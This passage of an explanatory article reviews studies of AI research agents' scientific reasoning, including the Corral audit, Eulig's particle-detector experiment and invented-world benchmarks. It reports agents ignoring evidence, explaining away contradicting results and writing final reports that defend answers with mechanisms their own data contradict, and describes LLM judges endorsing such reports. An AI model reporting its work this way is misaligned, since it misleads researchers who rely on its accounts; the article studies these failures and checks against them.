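| It adds hydrochloric acid, and a white solid forms | Test 2, evidence 2 | Evidence 2 informs hypothesis 1 |
| It proposes that the metal is silver | Hypothesis 1 | Leads to test 3; updates to hypothesis 2 |
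| It adds ammonia, and the solid does not dissolve | Test 3, evidence 3 | Evidence 3 informs the judgment |
| It notes that silver chloride would have dissolved | Judgment | Contradicts hypothesis 1; informs hypothesis 2 |
| It proposes lead and gives that as its answer | Hypothesis 2, final answer | None |

The chemistry is sound and the answer is correct. Barium would not have formed a solid with the acid, and ammonia would have dissolved the silver compound. The trace counts as revision after refutation, because the agent changed its answer from silver to lead in response to evidence. But it also counts as evidence non-uptake, because the agent never used the pH reading, and as an untested claim, because the agent ran no test after proposing lead.

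If the agent instead decides the ammonia was too weak and answers "silver", it has explained the result away. The ammonia result still counts as used, because it informed a judgment. The program would record a separate pattern, contradiction without repair, and would also record that no belief changed in the trace. The rate of evidence non-uptake therefore does not measure how often agents explain results away.

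### The rates

The table gives the share of traces that contain each pattern at least once. The overall rates come from the main text. The rates for each model come from the appendix and are averages across domains.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
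| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Contradiction without repair | Not given | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Agents failed to take up evidence in 82% of traces in workflow domains, 66% in retrosynthesis and 60% in hypothesis-driven domains. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires. Expanding the range of possibilities within a domain did not consistently change their reasoning patterns.

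The appendix reports 626 labelled traces, while Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619. The appendix is also inconsistent about how often models revised a belief after it was refuted. Its opening paragraphs give 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table they refer to gives 41% and 21%. The table's figures are probably right, because their average is close to the rate in the main text.

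### How much of the ignored evidence mattered

One unused result is enough to put a trace in the 68%. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving any given result unused, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unused result among 20 would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

An agent that used 95% of its results could therefore have a rate close to the study's. Longer traces also give an agent more chances to leave a result unused.

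Many unused results have no bearing on a hypothesis. Every tool reply counts as evidence, even a confirmation that the software saved a file. Such replies are common in workflow tasks, which may be why non-uptake is highest in those tasks, where there is least to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of non-uptake and the highest rate of revision after refutation, and it generally scored best on the tasks. A low rate of non-uptake is therefore not a sign of good scientific reasoning.

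The labelling method may inflate the rate further. The labeller records only what the text states, so a result that the model used without mentioning it counts as unused. The labeller also omits doubtful arrows, and it may miss links between early measurements and late conclusions because it reads in windows of 20 messages. In ion identification, the agent alone averages 39 messages.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the labeller on 95.7% of items. They apparently judged only the labels and arrows already in the graph. This kind of check is more likely to catch a wrong arrow than a missing one, and a missing arrow creates a case of non-uptake. The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of items, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance because they so rarely marked an item wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067, where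 1 is perfect agreement. A variant that sets chance agreement at 50% gave 0.853.

The 26% for revision after refutation is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. An agent whose first guess was right had no reason to change it, and its trace counts towards the 71% in which no belief changed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* restates the figure as revision after refutation in about a quarter of cases. That wording suggests that agents resisted three refutations out of four, which the study does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. One trace can contain both patterns, so these figures do not give an exact rate, but they suggest that this model often responded when it recognised a contradiction.

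Some of the failures in the traces were still serious. In one spectroscopy run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, but then guessed at other structures one by one without using the list.

In another run, the same model explained away a contrary result. It had proposed that the compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum to compare with the measured one. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The model wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate. That does not explain the mismatch, because a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure.

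A separate analysis, labelled by human experts instead of a model, supports the general finding. The experts read 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, covering both scaffolds, and marked notable behaviour at each step. They recorded 1,465 instances of an agent repeating tool calls without taking in new information, and 176 of an agent recognising a dead end and changing course. Only one expert marked each trace, so there is no measure of how consistent these judgments were.

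No human chemists attempted the tasks, so we can't say whether people would have done better. A chemist working on the ion task might well also record a pH reading and not use it. The biologists Dunbar observed followed up 69% of their unexpected results, but that is a share of anomalies, not of whole investigations.

### Newer models and faults with a known cause

Researchers can tell whether an unused result mattered only if they know which results could have settled the question. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a test where they knew which results these were, and ran it on seven models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. They argue that audits like the one by Ríos-García and colleagues can report symptoms but cannot locate the fault in the reasoning.

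Each task involves an invented organism with 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. One component is faulty, for example a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block the activity of genes, switch on signals, and observe the traits. It then has to name the fault and propose a treatment. The researchers could simulate every fault under every experiment, so they knew which results would distinguish the true fault from the other possible ones.

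All seven models were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Given 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all of them to health but correctly diagnosed only 55%. An agent can often compensate for a fault by changing another gene further along the network.

Missing evidence explains few of these errors. In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one rival explanation fitted the first observations but a further experiment could rule it out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet they gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. They had time to use the evidence, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first decisive result. In one session, three consecutive experiments counted against the gene G008 as the cause, but the agent still blamed it 14 experiments later.

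Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models records of real sessions, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6, with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| The full record, two rival causes, and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two rival causes, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record. When given a single result and the rival predictions, most also revised a contradicted hypothesis almost every time. They mainly struggled to work out what each hypothesis predicted. An agent that hasn't derived a prediction can't notice that a result differs from it, so some of what looks like stubbornness in a trace may be a failure to derive the prediction.

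The models also sometimes revised too readily. When the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, the right response was to call the result uninformative. The models did so in only 30–53% of cases, and otherwise they usually picked the numerically closer prediction.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) shows a failure at a later step. The researchers edited biological datasets so that the evidence for the expected answer disappeared or pointed the other way. With reversed evidence, agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells and genes, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. With the evidence removed, some agents reported that the data did not support an answer and then gave the original one anyway. These agents had noticed the problem, so an inability to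 derive predictions does not explain their answers.

### Base model or scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures they found to the base model and conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix them. If they are right, developers will have to change how they train models. The researchers base their conclusion on an experiment with injected traces and a statistical analysis of what determines success.

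For the experiment, the researchers chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They started new runs with part of an earlier trace already in the agent's history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software reran the tool calls in those steps, so the agent continued from a consistent state and had no sign that the steps were not its own.

In property prediction, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. In ion identification, spectroscopy and retrosynthesis, success rose only when the agent received a nearly complete trace. When the agent received late steps from failed runs, success fell to 12% or less in ion identification and spectroscopy but stayed at 40% or more in property prediction.

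Ríos-García and colleagues take the damage as a sign that earlier mistakes anchor the agent. That is plausible, but in ion identification the repeated steps also use up the sample, which may leave too little for a new approach. The benefit of a nearly complete successful trace is also hard to interpret, because most of the task is already done. The abstract states that faulty reasoning patterns persist even with this help, but the published results of the experiment are success rates, which do not show whether the agents ignored less evidence.

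The statistical analysis began with multiple-choice questions that measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain. The probability of a correct answer was

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers then used these abilities, along with the scaffold, the domain and other factors, to predict success on the research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and its difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

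In the abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the 41.4% to the base model as a whole. The appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning combined, which fits that description better. Using one figure rather than the other makes little difference to the comparison with scaffolds. A bigger problem is that a factor can explain variance only to the extent that it varies. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model phrased its requests. We can therefore infer little from the 1.5% about scaffolds that plan, keep a structured memory or use a second agent as a critic. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these, although the Corral project page lists planning and reflection scaffolds as supported.

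Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling on surface construction, and 0% and 80% on property prediction. Formatting is one likely reason, since 41% of this model's traces contained malformed messages. The statistical analysis does not include an interaction between model and scaffold, so it cannot represent a scaffold that suits one model and not another.

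*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* tests a scaffold in which the agent registers its hypotheses and can change its confidence in one only by attaching evidence. The researchers compared this scaffold with an ordinary planning scaffold, using GPT-5.5 in both and labelling the agents' steps with labels adapted from Ríos-García and colleagues. The planning agent devoted 83% of its labelled steps to tests and none to updating a belief. With the new scaffold, evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time.

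This shows that a scaffold can change what an agent does with evidence, or at least what it records. However, each scaffold had only three runs, and the labels partly follow from the scaffold's own tools, because attaching evidence that changes the agent's confidence automatically counts as a belief update. The comparison also does not show that the agent's conclusions became more accurate. The paper describes the scaffold and the base model as complementary, since weaker models made less use of the same tools. The evidence so far fits that description better than the claim that scaffolds hardly matter.

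The scientists who supervised the Corral study, Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan, make a broader case in a position paper with other colleagues. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that present agents are useful collaborators but unsuited to running natural science by themselves. They give four reasons:

- Researchers tend to give AI the problems that are easy to measure, whether or not those matter most.
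- Published papers, from which models learn, leave out failed attempts and the unwritten skills of the laboratory.
- Training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus.
- Most benchmarks reward single predictions and lack feedback from physical experiments.

The second reason bears most directly on anomalies. Published papers rarely record the surprise, tentative explanation and follow-up that led to a result, so a model has few examples to learn from. Bisht and colleagues also mention Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. This is conjecture, and Shechtman's human colleagues were hostile to the finding for years.

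They support the third reason with an experiment. Twelve models from four companies read 102 scientific papers and proposed new hypotheses extending each one. On the materials-science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Drawing ten hypotheses from ten models, rather than all ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. An agent with few alternatives to its working hypothesis may find it harder to give that hypothesis up, as Chinn and Brewer found with people. The experiment does not isolate the cause, though, because the models also share much of their training data.

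Bisht and colleagues consider the objection that human scientists are biased too. They reply that AI agents should be compared with science as a whole, where replication and criticism correct individual errors. Asking more AI systems would correct fewer errors if the systems all tend to think alike.

Their proposals include training on scientific simulators and keeping a public register of the hypotheses that AI systems intend to test. They also call for a persistent record of an agent's beliefs, in which each hypothesis has a probability and an anomaly can prompt a new hypothesis. They cite the 1.5% figure as evidence that scaffolding cannot fix the problem, but a belief record could be part of the scaffold. The register of hypotheses in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* is already a simple version of such a record.

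## A particle-detector experiment: right-looking answers defended with reasons the data contradict

Agents in the Corral study often left results unused. An agent can also use its results, reach an answer that holds up, and defend it with reasons its own data contradict. Eulig (2026) calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" in *Position*. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, had coding agents try to rediscover a known way to distinguish two kinds of particle in a simulated detector. Because the physics was familiar, Eulig could check the agents' explanations as well as their answers.

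A wrong explanation does the most harm when conditions change. The agent then expects the wrong results and may overlook one that it would have recognized as an anomaly if it had the right explanation.

### The first nanosecond

The simulated detector is a single light sensor in glacial ice, like those physicists use to study neutrinos. When a charged particle moves through ice faster than light travels in ice, it emits Cherenkov light in a cone at about 42 degrees to its path. The simulator sends particles past the sensor at a chosen distance and records when each photon arrives. Each simulation covers 50 events, with one particle per event, all of the same kind and energy.

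A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, travels in a straight line for 100 metres or more and emits a cone of light all the way. Only a short stretch of the track has its cone aimed at the sensor, and light from there arrives first, in a sharp burst. A thin tail of later photons follows, some scattered in the ice and others from delta rays, which are electrons that the muon knocks loose. By contrast, an electron sets off a cascade of secondary particles within a few metres, and their light arrives over about ten nanoseconds with no sharp front.

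The early-photon fraction uses this difference:

*f*(*W*) = *n*(*W*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of photons in the event and *n*(*W*) is the number that arrive less than a time *W* after the first one. A window of about one nanosecond works best. At 10 metres, the average is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

A more obvious choice is the standard deviation, σ, of the arrival times. Muons have the larger σ at 20 and 25 metres, by about 2 to 4 nanoseconds. At 10 metres the two values are almost equal, because a narrow burst with a few very late photons happens to have the same σ as a broad pulse. The late photons account for most of the muon's σ. When Eulig removed the last 5% of photons from each event at 10 metres, the muon's σ fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, while the early-photon fraction hardly changed.

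The early-photon fraction also fails to clearly separate muons from electrons at 25 metres, where only about four photons reach the sensor per event. The averages over roughly 500 events of each kind were 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, too close to tell apart. Eulig treats this as a shortage of data and recommends simulating more events. That could establish whether the averages differ, but a difference of 0.01 would hardly help to identify an individual particle. The known answer is therefore good only up to about 20 metres.

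### Four prompts

Eulig gave Claude Opus 4.6 four versions of the task and ran each version five times. The agent could write and run code, and it could use the simulator up to six times. It worked without human help until it had written a final report.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Found a sound timing measure | Correct answer, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question and the simulator | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
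| Five-step procedure | The question, with orders to plan plots, run simulations, refine the plots, list what could be wrong, and conclude | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Answer supplied | The formula for the early-photon fraction and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Partly false background | Two measures to compare, with one partly true claim and one false claim about them | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With the answer supplied, all five agents found that a window of 0.5 to 1 nanosecond worked best and warned that the measure became unreliable at 25 metres. They could do the calculations, so the difficulty in the open-ended runs was deciding what to calculate. But five open-ended runs are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed. Even if agents found a sound measure 45% of the time, all five would fail in about one in 20 such experiments.

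The five-step procedure brought the agents close to the answer. All five computed some version of the early-photon fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, which are wide enough to mix the muon's burst with the light that follows it. These four saw a weak difference, and the step that told them to list what could be wrong led them to drop the measure instead of refining it. Three then chose to count photons, and the fourth combined several quantities in a statistical classifier.

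Two of the agents given this procedure correctly explained that delta rays add late light to muon events. That explanation implies that a narrow window should work, but neither agent chose one. Gogleva and colleagues' agents had similar trouble working out what their hypotheses predicted.

The procedure scored 0 of 5 for wrong mechanisms, but four of the five final reports gave no physical explanation for the chosen measure, so they contained no mechanism to mark as wrong.

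### A window that stretches

Eulig coded a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions. The agent's measure had to work where the agent had shown it working. In the final report, the agent also had to either defend the measure with physics that the run's own data contradict or extend a claim beyond the distances that supported it. Eulig alone applied this rule, after the runs had finished. Anyone can recompute the numbers from the published data, but deciding whether a sentence in a report is a claim about physics takes judgment.

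That judgment matters most for the three open-ended runs. In each, the agent recognised that early light was important but defined "early" relative to the event, as the first 20–25% of the time between its first and last photons. Eulig recomputed the fraction for the same events with a fixed window:

| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
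| Relative, first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fixed, one nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Fixed, one nanosecond | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents saw the first row and concluded that the compact cascade gives electrons the sharper front. The third row shows the opposite. The relative window misled them because at 10 metres an electron event has about eight times as many photons as a muon event (a median of 114 against 14). With more photons, an event is more likely to include a very late one, and a single late photon lengthens the window.

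Two invented events show the effect. An electron event has 100 photons, of which 17 arrive in the first nanosecond, 92 in the first 12, and the last at 60 nanoseconds. A muon event has 16 photons, of which six arrive in the first nanosecond, 11 in the first four, and the last at 20 nanoseconds. A relative window of 20% lasts 12 nanoseconds for the electron and four for the muon, so the fraction of photons inside it is 0.92 for the electron and 0.69 for the muon. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the fractions are 0.17 and 0.38. The electron has the higher fraction under the relative window only because its window is three times as long.

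The agents already had every arrival time, so they could have made this comparison by changing a line or two of code. It would have shown that the sharp front belongs to the muon and pointed to the reason for the tie at 25 metres, where both kinds of event have about four photons and their windows stretch equally.

All three agents saw the difference fade with distance and limited their claims to short range. That was honest, but they did not treat the fading as a clue, much like the response that Chinn and Brewer call excluding the data. The cascade is just as compact when the sensor is farther away, so the fading was a reason to question their explanation.

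These three cases are weaker evidence of explaining away than the label suggests, because the agents never ran the test that gives the contrary figures of 0.17 and 0.37, so they had no result to dismiss. When one of them wrote that electrons "concentrate more photons in the leading edge", it was describing its own measure accurately. Eulig reads the sentence as a claim about when the light arrives, which is fair because the research question was about arrival times. A more lenient coder might have given the label to only one of the 20 runs instead of four.

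### The Gemini runs

Eulig also gave each prompt once to Gemini 2.5 Flash and once to Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older Google models. In three of these eight runs, the agent reached a correct answer but gave a wrong mechanism that its own data contradicted. Under the five-step procedure, Flash argued that electron events have the larger spread at every distance. In its simulations, electron events did have the larger spread at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73 for muons), but muons had the larger spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10) and at 25 metres (8.84 against 6.61).

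With the same prompt, Pro argued that muons always have the larger spread and proposed classifying events at 10 metres as muons if σ exceeded 3.79 nanoseconds. In its own data, electrons had the larger spread at that distance, so the rule would have tended to select electrons instead.

With the same procedure, five Claude runs produced no wrong mechanisms, while two Gemini runs produced two. The Gemini models also ran in a simpler scaffold, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

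The conference abstract of *Position* gives the count for Gemini as four of eight, but the full paper, prepared after acceptance, gives the current figure of three. The abstract's fourth case is almost certainly a run described in the full paper that failed in a different way. In that run, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that its measure separated the particles almost completely at 10 metres. Eulig recomputed the result as an AUC, the probability that the measure ranks a random muon and a random electron in the right order, and got 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Eulig classes the run as a "detectable failure" because the answer itself was wrong.

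### Rejecting a claim and checking an explanation

The prompt with partly false background said that muons should have the larger spread because their light comes from points all along a track, which holds at 20 and 25 metres. It also said that more of the electrons' light should come early because the cascade is compact, which is false. The prompt told the agents to compute both measures.

All five Claude agents rejected the false claim. At 10 and 20 metres, their tables showed an early-photon fraction about twice as large for muons as for electrons, and each agent said that this contradicted the background it had been given. By the standards of the earlier studies, they handled the contrary evidence well.

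One of the five then chose σ as its best measure. It wrote that the geometry of the track gives muons an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early-photon fraction on the grounds that which particle scored higher was not consistent, although its table had muons ahead at all three distances:

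| Distance | Early-photon fraction, muons | Early-photon fraction, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

Eulig concludes that an agent can be honest about the evidence at one step and not at the next, and the run does show that. It is less clear that the agent was stricter with someone else's claim than with its own, because the explanation it defended closely resembles the one in the prompt's first claim. The agent may have kept the half of the background that its data contradicted less plainly. The instructions also differed, since the prompt required the calculation that exposed the false claim but asked only for an explanation of the chosen measure, not for a test of that explanation.

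Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly with this prompt. It rejected the false claim, chose σ, and then found that electrons had the larger spread at 25 metres (8.89 nanoseconds against 8.04). It reported the reversal and attributed it to increased photon scattering, but still called σ a robust indicator. It explained the anomaly away, since it did not test the scattering explanation. The reversal was a chance fluctuation; when Eulig pools all the runs, muons have the larger spread at 25 metres. Repeating the simulation would probably have supported the agent's rule and shown that the scattering explanation was unnecessary.

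Controlled experiments give some reason to think that models are less likely to change an answer when it is shown as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and later let them change their answer, in most conditions after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when that choice was hidden. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the rates were nearly the same (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). But with its first answer hidden, the model overreacted to opposing advice, shifting its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory warranted.

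In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 models without extended reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap, and models trained to reason at length showed little or no gap. The gap was also much smaller for mistakes that models had really made, which they caught only 4.3–10.8% of the time even when the mistakes were presented as the user's. Most current research agents run on models that reason at length, so this bias probably explains little of their behavior.

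Prior knowledge is another possible cause. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude agents followed reversed evidence about genes in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names and in 93% when they saw meaningless codes instead. The idea that a long track spreads out the light is plausible physics that a model could bring to the task, whoever stated it first.

### The regime-shift test

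Eulig proposes a check that uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction for conditions the agent did not rely on. It has four steps:

1. Find the physical explanation in the agent's report.
2. Turn it into a prediction about which particle will score higher at another distance.
3. Look up the result at that distance, or run one more simulation to get it.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review before accepting it.

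Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electrons always have the larger spread, but its own table contradicts this at 20 metres, where σ is 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons.

The Claude run that chose σ is harder to catch this way. Its explanation predicts that muons have the larger spread at 10 metres, and they do (6.73 against 6.52). The explanation fails only if the checker also tests the predicted size, 10–15 nanoseconds. The result therefore depends on how carefully the checker turns the explanation into a numerical prediction.

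The test can also give the wrong result by chance. At 25 metres, the early-photon fraction came out in the wrong order in 11 of 26 single simulations of 50 events. If an agent explained that measure correctly and the checker tested the explanation at that distance with one new simulation, the test would flag it about two times in five. Repeating the simulation would help only if the true difference were large enough to see. Eulig's estimate that the test needs at most one extra simulation is too low for measurements this noisy.

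The test flags the Claude run with σ and the three Gemini runs, which are four of the seven cases. The three runs with a relative window need a second check, which computes the early-photon fraction with a fixed window and compares the results. This check requires knowing the right measure beforehand, so it suits replications and benchmarks but not new discoveries. Together the two checks flag all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after coding the runs, so this result doesn't show how many new cases they would catch. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, since a false mechanism can give correct predictions at every distance tested.

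Having another language model review the report would be cheaper. Eulig expects such reviewers to endorse arguments that are coherent but wrong, because they see only the stated reasoning. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* supports this concern with evidence from newer models. The researchers reversed the data, but the judge model had the original answer key and was not told about the reversal. It scored an agent that followed the new data above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. When instructed to grade whether the answer followed from the data, it did so more than 70% of the time.

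Scoring only the final answers works no better. In the same experiments, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly, and 83% without any data. The share fell to 41% when the agent also had to react to the evidence being removed and change its answer to match when the evidence was reversed.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that other recent systems also increasingly base trust on outside checks, which the model making the claims cannot write itself. One of these systems uses an atmospheric simulator to test every claim about how pollution behaves. Eulig also proposes that agents run the regime-shift test on their own explanations before they report. None of the open-ended runs did this unprompted, and Eulig has not yet tested whether instructing agents to do it would be enough.

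## Invented worlds: do agents fit the data to the laws they already know?

The particles in Eulig's experiment obeyed ordinary physics, so an agent's training could help or mislead it. Several research groups have removed that ambiguity by testing agents in simulated worlds whose laws are designed to make the textbook answer wrong. An agent that gives that answer has either not tested it or not accepted the results.

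Suppose gravity in an invented world weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. An agent moves two bodies from 1 metre apart to 4 metres apart. Newton's law predicts that the force will fall to a sixteenth, but the agent measures an eighth. It can keep Newton's law only by blaming the measurement or by assuming that something else, such as an unseen body, affects the force. The researchers wrote the simulator, so they know whether either explanation is true.

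### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 invented laws, made by changing the exponents or operators in twelve known laws from different areas of physics. The easy laws are one or two changes away from the original, and the hard ones three to six. The agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, reads the result, and eventually submits a formula. Each law appears once alone and twice inside a larger system whose other equations the agent is given, which makes 324 tasks. A formula is correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever its constants.

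| Model | All tasks | Hard laws in complex systems | All tasks, with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 40.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 16.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 4.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 5.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 0.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 18.9% |

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* reports scores for three 2026 models in a simple scaffold: 66.5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 37.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The scores are weak evidence about progress since GPT-5, because none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026 and the set-up differs from the original.

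A low score does not prove that an agent fell back on the law it already knew, because an agent that submitted Newton's law gets the same score as one that saw the law had changed but got the new one wrong. Reliance on known laws also cannot explain why GPT-5 solved 87.5% of the hard laws when they stood alone but only 40.3% in complex systems, because the laws were the same. Much of the difficulty must lie in separating one effect from the others. Keeping the data fixed and hiding the names gives better evidence of prior knowledge overriding data. Claude agents, for example, followed reversed evidence about genes far more often when they saw codes instead of gene names.

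The code tool helped the weaker models, which struggled with arithmetic, but every model that scored above 40% without it did worse with it. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points, which is close to the variation between runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost ten. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the tool to fit curves and settled for a formula that was good enough. To test this, they counted phrases that suggest exploration ("what if", "alternatively") or checking ("confirm", "verify"). When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash run code once, its share of exploratory phrases dropped sharply. Qwen3-235B, which gained from the tool, showed no such drop.

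They describe this evidence as correlational, and it covers only the two models whose reasoning they could read. Counting phrases is also crude, since an agent may write "verify" just before a check that overturns its hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 18,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task with the tool and about 32,000 without it. That fits the idea that it settled early, but the code may have replaced written calculations.

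### Unseen bodies and discarded results

The worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) depart further from ordinary physics. In some of the 22 worlds, forces reverse over time or invisible particles pull on visible ones. The agent has up to 16 rounds to release test particles and record their paths, with some random noise. It then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. The prompt warns that the laws may differ from our own. The agent passes if its predictions are accurate and a language model judges its explanation nearly complete. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. With five attempts per world, they passed 50.0% and 36.4%.

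In one world that neither model solved, ten invisible bodies affect the motion. Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened the pull of the visible bodies until the distant motion fitted. GPT-5.5 added either a spring-like force or fixed background orbits. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible bodies could produce, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic close encounters. Le Verrier explained Uranus's motion by proposing an unseen body, and the same kind of explanation would have been right here, so the agents did not fail because ordinary physics lacked a precedent.

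In another world, three kinds of particles respond to one another with different strengths. In all ten runs, the agent submitted the same strength for all particles. In two of the Claude runs, the agent had worked out the differences from the data but discarded them as overfitting, meaning a pattern read into noise. These two runs are clearer cases of explaining away than Eulig's, because the agent had already found the correct result.

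Wiemann and colleagues also looked for the main fault in each of 50 runs with inaccurate predictions:

| Main fault | Claude Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Did not design experiments to separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Other, mostly faulty code or numerical methods | 12 | 10 |

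Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the runs, including its own, and had to pick one fault for each, so these counts are rough. They suggest that agents more often fail to come up with the right alternative than dismiss a result that points to it.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models tested, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to choose a law early and then adjust its parameters. In the world with three kinds of particles, GPT-5.5 ran four fits in a row that stalled at about the same error and did not try another kind of law.

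### The Albert trial

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, ran a trial to find out whether AI can discover rules it has never seen. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the agent, Albert, and its five simulated worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. Its scaffold gives the model separate roles for proposing several hypotheses, choosing which to test, carrying out the experiment, and condensing old records when they grow too long.

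Rowstron and Chadha tested Gemini and GPT models and counted the rules each model found in its best of three runs per world. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some of those rules were not found by any model.

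These scores count against the claim that models can only produce simple variations on rules from their training. The evidence is stronger if the rules are stranger, but outsiders can't judge how strange they are because ARIA keeps them secret so that future models can't train on them. Rowstron and Chadha also suggest that worlds built with the help of language models may favour language models.

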